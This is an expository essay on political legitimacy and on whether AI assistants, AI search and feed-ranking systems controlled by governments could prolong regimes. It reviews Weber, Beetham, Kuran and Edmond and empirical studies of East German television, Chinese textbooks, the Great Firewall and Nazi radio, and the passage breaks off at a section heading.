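# How AI Systems That Shape Public Understanding May Prolong the Legitimacy of Political Orders

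## What does it mean for an order to last because people think it is right?

Political legitimacy is the belief, among the people who live under an order, that the order is right or appropriate. An order can be any lasting arrangement of power or rules, such as a regime, a constitution or the distribution of control over a technology. Social scientists have debated for about a century how much this belief helps keep orders in place, compared with force, money and habit. The debate now extends to artificial intelligence, because many people learn about public affairs through assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, search engines that write an answer instead of listing pages, and software that picks the posts in a social media feed. An order's defenders, meaning the governments, parties, owners and firms that benefit from it and act to keep it, control some of these systems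 and can influence others. As a result, citizens may accept the order for longer than they otherwise would.

### Legitimacy as a belief

The definition goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who asked in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) why people obey commands. Some obey from custom, some for personal advantage, and some out of affection or principle. Weber thought that these motives, even combined, were too unreliable to support a system of authority, and that people normally also believe the system is legitimate. Rulers in every such system therefore try "to establish and to cultivate" this belief, an effort social scientists call legitimation.

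Weber's concept is descriptive. It concerns what people believe about an authority and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes, uses no normative criteria. A sociologist can report that most of a population regards a dictatorship as rightful without agreeing with them. That finding does not settle whether the dictatorship deserves their support or whether they formed their view freely and with good information.

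Obedience is poor evidence that people think an order is right. Weber noted that people may fake loyalty because it benefits them, or submit because they are weak and see no acceptable alternative. Political scientists now use the term preference falsification when someone publicly supports an order but privately rejects it. Weber also described rulers so secure that they could stop even pretending to their subjects that their rule was legitimate. Such rulers still depend on their guards and officials, whose reasons for accepting them continue to shape the whole system. So it matters who believes an order is right, as well as how many people do.

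The British political theorist David Beetham thought Weber's influence on this subject was "an almost unqualified disaster". In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) argued that if legitimacy is only a belief, social scientists will be tempted to treat it as something the powerful manufacture. On that view, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were bad, not because anything was wrong with their rule. Beetham proposed that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, rulers and ruled share beliefs that can justify those rules, and the ruled have visibly consented.

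Beetham gives the example of British voters, who believe that an election should produce a representative parliament. Under their first-past-the-post system, results had come to differ more and more from the shares of votes cast. This made the system harder to justify by the voters' own beliefs, even though those beliefs hadn't changed, and it happened before the public took much notice. Even if we keep Weber's definition, as most social scientists have, the example shows that an order's performance can drift from the standard by which people accept it some time before they stop accepting it. Anything that shapes what people notice could lengthen that interval.

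### Four explanations of why institutions last

Institutional reproduction is the process by which an order lasts after the causes that created it have gone. In *Path dependence in historical sociology*, Mahoney (2000) distinguished four explanations of it. The utilitarian explanation is that people keep an institution because they expect to lose more than they would gain by changing it. The functional explanation is that the institution persists because it is useful to a larger system. The power explanation is that an elite benefits from the institution and is strong enough to maintain it. The legitimation explanation is that people keep the institution because they think it is right to do so.

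The last two each describe a cycle. In the power cycle an institution gives one group an advantage over others, the group uses its advantage to extend the institution, and the extension makes the group stronger still. The legitimation cycle runs through people's standards of judgment:

1. An institution that wins out early sets the standard of what is appropriate.
2. People judge the institution by this standard, find that it passes, and keep it.
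3. Its survival strengthens the standard, and the next judgment comes out in its favour more easily.

In a hereditary monarchy, once a son has followed his father to the throne, people come to see descent as what makes a king proper. When the throne is next vacant, they ask who the heir is rather than who would govern best. Each orderly succession makes descent seem more obviously the right test.

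Belief in this sense ranges from "active moral approval to passive acquiescence" in Mahoney's legitimation explanation, which Sarigil (2014) quotes at length in *Showing the path to path dependence*. Sarigil adds habit as a further mechanism. People who follow a routine without thinking about it sustain an institution without judging it right or profitable, so long survival does not by itself prove legitimacy. Ebbinghaus (2005), in *Can Path Dependence Explain Institutional Change?*, likewise says that for each of the four explanations, researchers have to show that the mechanism is at work before they credit it with an institution's persistence.

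Ebbinghaus also explains change by showing how each mechanism can break down. The legitimation cycle fails when an institution's script fits real conditions less and less well, or when new ideas lead people to question what they had taken for granted. Weber had described one such failure, in which a charismatic leader is likely to lose authority when their leadership stops benefiting the followers. In imperial China, for example, a drought or flood could oblige the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate.

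### Why the losers might approve

People who gain from an institution have a clear reason to adopt its standard, but the political scientist Federico Ferrara points out in *The Development of Political Institutions* (2022) that Mahoney's cycle doesn't explain why those who do worst out of it would come to see it as legitimate. Ferrara argues that the cycle can't be explained by saying the institution matches ideas these people already held, because those ideas would then produce the legitimacy and the institution would add nothing.

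Beetham offers a better answer: a system of power produces much of the evidence for its own justification. It does so in three ways.

The first concerns merit. Rulers justify inequality by pointing to their superior qualities. People whom the rules exclude from high positions rarely get the chance to acquire or display those qualities, so they do look less fit for office. Schools that prepare children for different roles have the same effect, even where selection is fairly open.

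The second concerns the common interest. When one group controls something that everybody needs, such as employment or physical security, society can meet that need only on terms that suit the group. So the claim that the group's power serves everyone is true as far as anyone can observe. A person has to look beyond existing arrangements to see that the need might be met without the group's power.

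The third element is consent. Someone without land or capital agrees to work for someone who has both. The agreement looks voluntary because no one made a threat, although the rules of property created the need for it. Oaths and elections work similarly. Whatever a person's motive for taking part, the act creates a commitment and shows third parties that the rulers have support.

Ferrara accepts all this but finds that it lacks a psychological explanation of why people do not see through evidence that the system itself has produced. Ferrara draws on two bodies of research to provide one.

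People can come to think an order is right by justifying their own obedience to it. When their conduct conflicts with their beliefs, they feel discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and they often relieve it by changing the belief. A citizen who obeys a rule out of convenience would rather not see this as convenience or cowardice, and so comes to regard the rule as fair, which makes it easier to obey again. Other people see widespread obedience and obey too because they want to fit in. Opponents grow reluctant to speak, and alternatives lose credibility. Ferrara suspects that the pressure to justify obedience is strongest for people who have complied with a rule they had thought unjust, since they have the most to explain to themselves.

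This part of the argument has since become less secure. Psychologists have long tested it by having people write an essay against their own opinion and then measuring whether the opinion changes. In the classic result, it changes more when the writers feel that they chose the task. A group of laboratories repeated the test with students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees. Students given a choice about the essay were no more likely to change their attitude than those told to write it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. The research paper, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), concludes that the results call into question whether this method gives robust evidence for dissonance theory. Choice matters to Ferrara's argument because it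 assumes that people rationalise obedience that feels more or less voluntary, and feel much less need to do so when a threat explains their conduct. If choice makes no difference, then either forced obedience also changes minds, or something other than dissonance is changing them.

Ferrara's other source is the theory of system justification, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji set out in 1994. According to the theory, people tend to see a system they cannot escape as fair, and they will accept unflattering stereotypes of their own group to do so. The disadvantaged may even be the system's firmest supporters, because they have the most deprivation to explain. Ferrara reports supporting experiments, including one from 1977 in which people underestimated how much the powerful owed their apparent qualities to the advantages of their role. The usual explanation of why people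 justify the system is that they feel anxious when they admit they are subject to an unjust one, but Ferrara calls this explanation more speculative.

The same mechanisms that can build an institution's legitimacy can also weaken it. People sometimes resent a restriction and value the lost freedom more than before. If enough of them refuse to comply, the wish to fit in and the wish to justify oneself both favour refusal. Ferrara's book is theoretical, and its psychological support comes largely from experiments on individuals and small groups. Only the history of regimes can settle whether those with more legitimacy last longer.

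### Why persuasion from above is the weaker force

Beetham and Ferrara both think that people accept orders mainly because of these processes and much less because of indoctrination. This is a serious objection to any claim that control of AI systems prolongs an order.

Beetham argues that even the twentieth-century regimes that came closest to total control of information could not guarantee that their populations believed the official message. Their control could make people sceptical of official sources in general, so that the regimes were not believed when they most needed to be. People judge what they hear against their existing assumptions and experience; they are, in Beetham's phrase, "more like a sieve than a sponge". Information also needs some independence from the powerful to seem authentic. Ferrara adds that conformity and self-justification shape people's preferences more effectively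 than propaganda does.

Beetham and Ferrara both accept that messages from above can have some effect. Beetham calls the direct influence of the powerful over ideas undeniable, though often exaggerated. Ferrara observes that people who already want to justify the system, or their own compliance with it, become more receptive to public relations on its behalf. Propaganda then works more by giving reasons to people who are looking for them than by creating beliefs.

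Two features of AI systems bear on this objection. First, they appear independent. Readers of a party newspaper know who publishes it, but an AI assistant's answer doesn't name a publisher, so people may not distrust it as Beetham's sceptical citizens distrusted official sources. Second, AI systems can compare political systems for people. Beetham held that people can challenge the evidence a system creates for itself only from a standpoint outside it, for instance by comparing it with other arrangements, or when social change undermines that evidence from within. Very few people can compare countries from experience, so they rely on other people, and now also on AI systems, to do it for them. How much either feature matters in practice is an empirical question.

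### How AI systems produce what people see

An assistant runs on a language model, a program trained to continue text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Claims and phrases that recur in the text become more likely in the model's output. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. This shapes its manner, how it treats disputed questions and what it refuses to discuss. The company that offers the assistant can also give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

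In AI search, software first looks for documents that match the user's question and passes extracts to the model, which writes its answer from them. Many assistants now also do this for questions about recent events.

A recommender system chooses and orders items that other people have made. It collects candidates for each user, predicts how likely the user is to click on, watch or share each one, combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. The company chooses the weights in that score, and a small change in them can move a whole class of posts up or down in millions of feeds.

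Someone can intervene in an AI system at five points: the pretraining text, post-training, the system prompt, the retrieved sources and the ranking. A government that owns no AI company can still publish a great deal of text, and some of it will end up in pretraining data and in search results. The developer and the operator control post-training and the system prompt, so an outsider has to go through them, by law, pressure or purchase. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but new pretraining text has no effect until somebody trains another model on it. Users can inspect very little of this. They may see which sources an answer cites, but not which ones the search left out.

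### The chain from power to belief and back

In a hypothetical country, one party has governed for twenty years. It justifies its rule by its competence, and incomes rose for most of that time. Citizens came to judge any government by whether incomes rise, as in Mahoney's cycle. Then wages fall for three years in a row while they rise in neighbouring countries. The party's own standard now counts against it. Most citizens ask the same AI assistant about the economy, and its developer needs a government licence to operate.

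The party's influence over the assistant prolongs the party's legitimacy if citizens go on accepting its rule after wages fall for longer than they would have if the party could not influence the assistant. Nobody can observe how long they would have accepted it in that case, which is one reason no study has yet tested the whole process. The existing evidence covers four separate links in the process.

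The first link is the influence of those in power on AI systems' answers. Officials tell the developer which explanations they consider responsible, and the developer adjusts the assistant's post-training and system prompt. When users ask why wages are falling, the assistant now attributes this to world prices and leaves out the neighbours.

The second link is between what the systems say and what people believe. Workers can see that their pay has fallen, and no answer will convince them otherwise. But they can't tell from a payslip why it fell or whether another government would have done better. If the answers persuade them on those two points, their belief in the party's competence declines more slowly.

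The third link leads from belief to the survival of the order. The belief has to change what people do, such as when a teacher stays out of a strike, an official keeps carrying out orders, or enough voters return the party at the next election. If the police would have kept the party in office anyway, the belief has not prolonged the order. The assistant might also help the party without changing anyone's mind, for example by withholding news that would let the party's opponents find each other. Mahoney's power explanation would cover that case.

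In the fourth link, citizens' beliefs affect the AI systems in turn. Citizens who accept the story about world prices repeat it in posts, articles and school essays, and developers collect such text to train the next model. Users also give better ratings to answers they agree with. The party is still in office and still issues the licence. The next model may then give the party's explanation without anyone having to ask for it.

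## Did control of earlier media keep regimes in place?

Governments controlled schools, newspapers and broadcasters long before AI assistants existed, so earlier media offer the best evidence on whether such control prolongs a regime. Some political scientists expect it to have little effect because they doubt that regimes depend on public belief at all.

Adam Przeworski argued in the 1980s that a regime's stability depends on whether its subjects have an organised alternative. People can despise their government for decades and still obey it, because one person who stops obeying achieves nothing and risks a great deal. They have a real choice only when a party, union or movement could plausibly take over. In this view, a regime may be safe until then even if hardly anyone thinks it legitimate.

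James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village in the late 1970s. Poor villagers deferred to rich farmers in public but mocked them among themselves, and they pilfered and worked slowly when they could get away with it. Scott regarded the deference as a performance that prudent people put on in front of those who can hurt them, rather than as a sign of consent.

If Przeworski is right, control of the media can still prolong a regime, but mainly by keeping opponents from organising. Surveys are doubtful evidence if Scott is right, because people may feign support for the government when a stranger asks them about it.

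### Belief as one support among three

Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, argues that autocracies need belief as well as force, because modern autocrats depend on the people they rule in too many ways to govern by force alone for long. In this account, three things keep autocracies stable: legitimation, repression and co-optation, which means giving potential rivals a stake in the regime, for example through posts in the ruling party or seats in parliament. Together they deal with threats from ordinary citizens, organised opponents and the elite.

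In one example, Mexicans kept electing the Institutional Revolutionary Party for decades, and its support rose when the economy grew. A younger generation that had not known those years of growth voted it out in 2000. In East Germany, the communist government came under pressure in the 1970s to deliver results instead of utopian promises, and it failed to do so. Gerschewski acknowledges that such cases are illustrations and not systematic evidence.

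The reply also depends on a broad definition of legitimation. For Gerschewski, legitimation aims at anything from active consent to "mere toleration". Scott's villagers tolerated the rich farmers, so by this definition their behaviour could count as successful legitimation. This makes it easier to defend the claim that every autocracy needs some legitimation, but we learn less from that claim about whether people think the regime is right.

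Tests of the model have given it mixed support. Lueders and Croissant found in 2014 that it explained little about the survival of competitive autocracies, where opposition parties can contest elections on unfair terms. Schneider and Maerz (2017), in *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies*, reanalysed the same data, which cover elections between 1990 and 2009. They looked separately for combinations of the three pillars that accompany survival and breakdown. No pillar mattered on its own. Two types of regime, distinguished by how they legitimated themselves, tended to survive. The model poorly explained why autocracies break down.

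So belief may help stabilise a regime when the other supports fit with it, but a government that improves its image while its elite is splitting may gain nothing. Gerschewski's later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, develops the idea that these supports work in combination and tests it on forty-five East Asian autocracies since the Second World War. Some autocracies mobilise people against an enemy, which makes harsh repression look justified. Others keep politics out of people's lives and satisfy them with order and material comfort. A government of the second kind may gain more from entertainment than from propaganda.

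### What media did to people's opinions

Self-selection complicates research on media and regime support. People who dislike their government are more likely to seek out foreign news, so a critical audience may have been critical before it tuned in. The best studies examine people whose exposure depended on something other than their politics, such as the terrain where they lived or the year they started school.

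West German television reached most of East Germany, but terrain and distance cut off much of the Dresden district. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, most of them in their teens and twenties, taken in the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere. Most people around Dresden could not watch it whatever their politics, so Kern and Hainmueller could measure the effect of watching by comparing opinion there with opinion in other districts and adjusting for how many people watched in each. The Dresden district resembled the others in housing, health care and how it voted in 1946. East Germans moved to another county only once in 64 years on average, so few are likely to have moved for better reception.

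Kern and Hainmueller found that Western television raised support for the East German regime by 11 to 15%, though many scholars had assumed that it undermined the regime. They measured support by agreement with statements about Marxism-Leninism, attachment to East Germany and how the government used its power. A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers shows almost no difference in support, probably because dissatisfied people were keener to watch.

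Kern and Hainmueller conclude that East Germans watched West German television mainly for entertainment, and that a few hours' escape each evening from queues, shortages and ideological instruction made the regime easier to tolerate. Viewers were more satisfied with their leisure, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They also agreed more with Marxism-Leninism, so contentment seems to have affected how people answered questions about ideology. Western news about unemployment, crime and drugs might also have put viewers off capitalism, but the evidence for this is much less clear. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but that estimate is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

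Local officials noticed the same thing. Residents of the town of Weissenberg had put up an illegal satellite dish, and the authorities wanted it removed. The mayor and local party officials objected that people had become more positive about the regime and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. These officials had reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to avoid a confrontation with the whole town. But the party leadership received similar reports from elsewhere, and in August 1988 it lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

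Unlike East Germans, who chose what to watch, Chinese high-school students had no choice about their politics textbooks. The government introduced new ones between 2004 and 2010, a few provinces at a time, with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". Students read, for instance, that political participation is orderly only under the leadership of the Communist Party, and that markets left to themselves cause instability and widen income gaps.

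For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates in 2013. They compared students from the same province who had started high school a year apart, one group with the old textbooks and the other with the new. They also accounted for differences between the same year groups in provinces where the textbooks had not changed.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They rated China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestricted democracy and free markets. These opinions moved by roughly 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates. A persuasion rate is the share of people who adopted the government's preferred view, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across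 their questions was 8%, and for more than a quarter of the questions it exceeded 20%. They cite an estimated persuasion rate of 3 to 8% for the American news channel Fox News.

The books did not change every attitude they were meant to change. Their effect on national identity was too small to distinguish from chance. Support for protecting the environment may even have fallen, perhaps because students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth.

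These results are hard to reconcile with Beetham's view that people discount what they hear from official sources. The students knew that the government shaped the curriculum, had internet access, and attended Peking University, which has a reputation for liberal views. The effect was similar among science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less, so pressure to pass exams does not seem to explain it. Three years of lessons may persuade people more than a news bulletin does.

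The students may also have been saying what they thought they should. El-Menshawy warns in *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying* that surveillance leads survey respondents in autocracies to censor themselves. Cantoni and colleagues have some evidence that these students did not. About 65% of them rated their trust in local government at three or lower out of five, so most did not feel obliged to praise it. If the new books had merely made students more agreeable, their trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations might also have changed, but it did not. The researchers still cannot rule out that the books taught students which views were acceptable to express.

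Chinese students could bypass the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites, with tools that cost at most $25 a month. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested what would happen if the tools were free, in an 18-month experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group free access and, for four months, encouraged some of its members to read Western news.

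Nearly half of the students given free access to the uncensored internet never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Encouraging students with newsletters and quizzes with small cash prizes raised their reading of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by a Stanford research centre. These students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of those new to uncensored news later paid for access themselves.

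Chen and Yang infer that the students had been held back by underestimating what foreign news was worth to them, not by fear, because the quizzes did nothing to make reading it safer. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang adds that a generation raised on a blocked internet may have little demand for foreign information.

The students who read foreign news changed their opinions considerably. Their trust in the government was 21.3% lower than that of unexposed students, SCCEI reports, and they rated its economic and political performance more than a point lower on a ten-point scale. They passed on only some of what they learned. When one student knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used these figures to simulate wider access. In the simulation,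 free tools alone did not spread sensitive news through the student population, even when many more students had them, but free tools combined with encouragement for everyone did.

Much of the firewall's effect therefore arose because students never thought to look for what it blocked. An AI assistant that leaves a subject out of its answers could similarly keep people unaware of it, while one that raised the subject unasked might have the same effect as the quizzes.

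Both Chinese studies concern students at elite universities. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) compares survey answers from 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with the spread of 3G, the networks that brought fast internet to mobile phones. Approval of the government fell as coverage grew, but only where the government did not censor the internet. It fell further where the internet was free but the government censored the press and television. According to *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2021), a decade of 3G expansion reduced approval by the same amount as a 2.2-percentage-point rise in unemployment.

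In the few countries with the least corruption, mobile internet raised approval instead. Guriev and colleagues think it helped people learn about real corruption. When journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak of records on offshore companies, people in regions with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt. How much a government gains by controlling information therefore depends partly on what it has to hide.

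### From opinions to actions

The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Cantoni and colleagues found no clear difference in political activity between students who had used the old textbooks and those who had used the new ones. The students had few opportunities to take part in politics. First-years, for example, had arrived in Beijing after its last local election. Those who had used the new books were less likely to have bought shares or bonds, which fits their greater distrust of markets.

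Cantoni and colleagues used the Asian Barometer, a survey of the wider population, to estimate how the new textbooks might affect the students' behavior later in life. Among educated respondents in mainland China, those who trusted local officials more were less likely to have joined a demonstration or refused to pay taxes. If trust has the same effect on the Peking University students, the new textbooks would make them 15 to 20% less likely to do either. This estimate is a projection from a correlation, and both acts are rare. About 3% of the respondents had been to a demonstration in the previous three years.

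In the firewall experiment, students who read foreign news became 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, according to SCCEI. Chen and Yang found no change in protest or other direct engagement with the regime. It isn't obvious whether the government would be weaker if these students left, because it would lose graduates it may need but also some of its critics.

East Germans who wanted to leave had to apply for an exit visa, and applicants risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted. Because of these risks, an application is better evidence of discontent than a survey answer, which partly addresses Scott's objection. Kern and Hainmueller found that between 1985 and 1988, people in the parts of the Dresden district without West German television applied at more than twice the rate of those with at least partial reception (6.0 applications per 1,000 residents against 2.8). The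 comparison covers only sixteen counties, but the pattern held in all four years and matches the survey.

Researchers can measure voting more widely than any other form of political behaviour. Guriev and colleagues found that the spread of mobile internet in Europe reduced the vote for governing parties and raised it for anti-establishment populists, but not for other opposition parties. These voters turned against their governments, but replacing a government through an election leaves a democratic order in place.

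Germany between the wars is a more serious case, because the political order was at stake and each side in turn controlled the same radio network. Until 1929 the stations broadcast almost no politics. The governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, then introduced political news that favoured them and kept the Nazis off the air almost entirely. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the radio, and he spoke on it sixteen times in the five weeks before the March election. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) estimated radio signal strength in each of 958 districts and compared the districts' election results as the content of the broadcasts changed.

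Radio in Germany helped whoever controlled it, first the Weimar government and then, from January 1933, the Nazis. The Nazis won about 18% of the vote in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3% if there had been no radio. In March 1933 they won 43.9%, which the study estimates was about 2.9 percentage points more than they would have won without radio broadcasts after January. That is roughly a quarter of their gain since the previous election, even though the broadcasts were aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. During the 1933 campaign the Nazis were also arresting communist leaders and breaking up their opponents' meetings. Radio also brought the party new members in 1933, which it had not done before.

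Because election results no longer measured opinion under the dictatorship, Adena and colleagues looked at the persecution of Jews. They counted deportations before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and open letters to the anti-Semitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, Nazi radio increased both. The effect was greatest in places with a history of anti-Semitism, such as those where townspeople had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In places that had long had a sizeable Jewish community but little anti-Semitism, radio reduced the number of deportations and letters.

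Denunciations fell in some places, so at least part of the propaganda's effect must have come from listeners changing their minds, in one direction or the other. If propaganda had only shown people who already hated their neighbours that they could now act on that hatred without punishment, denunciations would not have fallen anywhere. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who found the message unbelievable thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it, which may have made them harder to persuade by other means. These findings support Beetham's claim that people judge official messages against their existing assumptions.

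### From actions to survival

None of these five studies measured whether a regime lasted longer. They mostly compare people or places under the same government, which lasts equally long for all of them. The tests of Gerschewski's model do measure survival, but they compare whole regimes and do not isolate what the media contributed.

East Germany comes closer than most cases to answering this question. The Berlin Wall fell within a year of the survey in which West German television appeared to strengthen support for the regime. Kern compared counties that could receive West German television with similar counties that could not. As The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, reported, Kern found no support for the common belief that it helped bring the regime down by showing East Germans that others were protesting successfully. On this evidence, television neither spread the protests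 nor made people content enough to prevent them.

The Weimar Republic's radio broadcasts against the Nazis reduced the Nazi vote at each of the three parliamentary elections between 1930 and 1932, but they could not remove the discontent that the Depression had caused. The Nazis' share of the vote had fallen from 37.3% in July 1932 to 33.1% in November by the time conservative politicians, who hoped to constrain Hitler, negotiated his appointment as chancellor. In Gerschewski's terms, the republic lost elite support while public support for its enemies was declining.

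In the second half of 1932 the government had also merged the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry and ordered them to give ministers an hour of airtime each day. When Hitler took office a few months later, the Nazis inherited a centralised network that already broadcast for the government of the day.

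## When does controlling information prevent opposition?

The East German government looked secure at the beginning of 1989 but had lost control of the country by the end of the year, which surprised nearly everyone, including the people who brought it about. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, published a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that revolutions are hard to foresee because of preference falsification, in which people who dislike their government tend to hide their views while the opposition looks weak. Other researchers have since modelled what a government can gain by shaping what citizens know about its strength, its competence and one another. In several of these accounts, controlling information keeps a regime in power without persuading anyone that it is right.

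### Hidden opposition

In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing how others will reward or punish them and how unpleasant it is to misrepresent their views. They ignore the effect of their choice on who governs, because one person's effect is tiny. The rewards of joining a side grow with the number of people already on it, and pretending is more unpleasant the further people's real views are from what they say. Each person therefore has a threshold, which is how large the opposition must be before they will join it openly.

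Kuran works with a continuous population, but ten people can illustrate how thresholds work. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. Suppose the ten thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, which brings out the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring out a third, and so on until all ten are protesting.

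If the second person were slightly more cautious and waited for two protesters instead of one, the first person would still go out but would protest alone, because nobody else is willing to join a single protester.

Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey would find almost the same level of discontent in both groups, so it would not predict which government was about to face a mass protest. The ten people could not predict it either, because they don't know each other's thresholds.

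In one of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population privately agrees with the opposition's entire programme. If people came to expect that more than 15% would support the opposition openly, everyone would end up supporting it. But everyone expects no open support, so nobody offers any, and the government appears to have unanimous support. In another case, people are content enough that no change in expectations could start a revolution. Kuran concludes that discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself.

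The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 fits this account well. Sixteen months before the monarchy ended, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after April, when his permission to stay in France would end.

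In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe. He argued that by hiding their hostility, East Europeans had given governments they despised "an aura of invincibility" and had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. The theory is hard to test because thresholds are invisible until people act on them. Kuran also predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world, so a failure to foresee one counts in the theory's favour.

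People in this model respond to how large they expect the opposition to be, and governments can influence that expectation. In the group whose thresholds run from 0 to 9, the second person joins only if they find out that the first is protesting. A government that suppresses this news stops the protest from growing as effectively as if it had made the second person more cautious, without improving anyone's opinion of the government.

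### Exaggerated strength

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) describes a government that, unlike the one in Kuran's model, shapes what people know. All the citizens want the regime gone and are unsure only whether they can defeat it. The regime's strength, θ, is the share of citizens who would have to act together to bring it down, so a regime with a strength of 0.4 falls if more than 40% act. Those who join a failed uprising end up worse off than if they had stayed out. Each citizen therefore acts only if the chance of success seems high enough, and that chance depends on what the others do.

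Citizens learn about the regime's strength from the media. Owners of media outlets want to report the truth, but they also want to accommodate the regime, which lobbies and bullies them behind the scenes. The average report, y, comes out as

y = θ + (1 − r)a

where a is the amount by which the regime tries to exaggerate its strength, and r is the media's reliability, meaning the weight that outlets give to the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Take a regime with a true strength of 0.4 that tries to add 0.3. If r is 0.5, the media report a strength of 0.55. If r is 0.9, they report 0.43.

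Each citizen forms a slightly different impression, depending on what they happen to read and hear. With more outlets, these random errors average out, and people's impressions gather more closely around the average report. Edmond calls this an increase in the quantity of information.

More information may not hurt a regime that is lying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that citizens act if they think the regime's strength is below 0.5. Its true strength is 0.4 in both of the cases below, so it falls if more than 40% of them act. With few outlets, citizens' impressions of its strength have a standard deviation of 0.3. With a hundred times as many outlets, the standard deviation is 0.03.

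| | Few outlets | Many outlets |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable media (r = 0.9, average report 0.43) | 59% act; the regime falls | 99% act; the regime falls |
| Less reliable media (r = 0.5, average report 0.55) | 43% act; the regime falls | 5% act; the regime survives |

When impressions vary widely, many citizens think the regime is weak whatever the media report, and enough of them act to overthrow it. When impressions are close together, a modest exaggeration moves almost everybody across 0.5 at once.

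The table doesn't show why exaggeration can mislead Edmond's citizens, who are rational and know that regimes exaggerate. They could subtract the exaggeration if every regime exaggerated by the same amount, but the amount depends on the regime's strength. The weakest regimes don't exaggerate, because it takes effort and they will fall anyway. Regimes just strong enough to be saved have a great deal to gain from exaggerating, and very strong ones have little. In the simplest version of the model, all the regimes that exaggerate produce the same average report, which matches that of a stronger regime, so a citizen who sees the report cannot tell which of them it came from.

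Citizens also have to guess what other citizens have concluded, and Edmond shows that this can protect a regime. If all citizens had very precise information, those who could pool their knowledge and act as one would work out the regime's true strength and overthrow every regime that an uprising could defeat, while citizens acting separately would overthrow none of them.

Manipulating the media can help a regime a great deal. Suppose citizens will act if they see at least a one-in-four chance of success. Without manipulation, every regime with a strength below 0.75 would be overthrown, however many media outlets there were. With manipulation, this cut-off falls towards zero as information becomes more precise. But extra information helps the regime only once there is already enough of it. If citizens need better than even odds before acting, the first increases in information may hurt the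 regime and only later ones help it.

Higher reliability has the opposite effect to more information, and a stronger one. Edmond measures reliability here by the cost to the regime of moving the average report by a given amount. This cost is proportional to 1/(1 − r), so it is five times as high when r is 0.9 as when r is 0.5. If the regime's costs rise in proportion to its exaggeration, a given percentage rise in this measure has exactly twice the effect of the same percentage rise in the quantity of information.

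The factor of two comes from how random errors average out. It takes four times as many outlets to halve the spread of people's impressions. To change many decisions, the regime has to move the average report by a lot compared with that spread. Doubling the measure of reliability doubles the effort this takes, and the number of outlets must quadruple to bring the effort back down. So if a new technology raises both reliability and the number of outlets by 20%, the regime is worse off.

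Edmond uses this result to compare media technologies. Radio and cinema gave people more information through channels that a regime could easily control, and both the added information and the ease of control favoured the regime. The Nazi government subsidised cheap radio sets, and by 1939 about 70% of German households had one. Social media also increased the quantity of information, but Edmond expected them to be harder to manipulate, so their overall effect could either help or hurt a regime.

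In some of Edmond's numerical examples, the regime's chances of survival improved even when citizens received more information from outlets it could not influence. Its advantage disappears only when these independent outlets are so informative that citizens stop relying on the ones it can influence.

### When exaggeration fails

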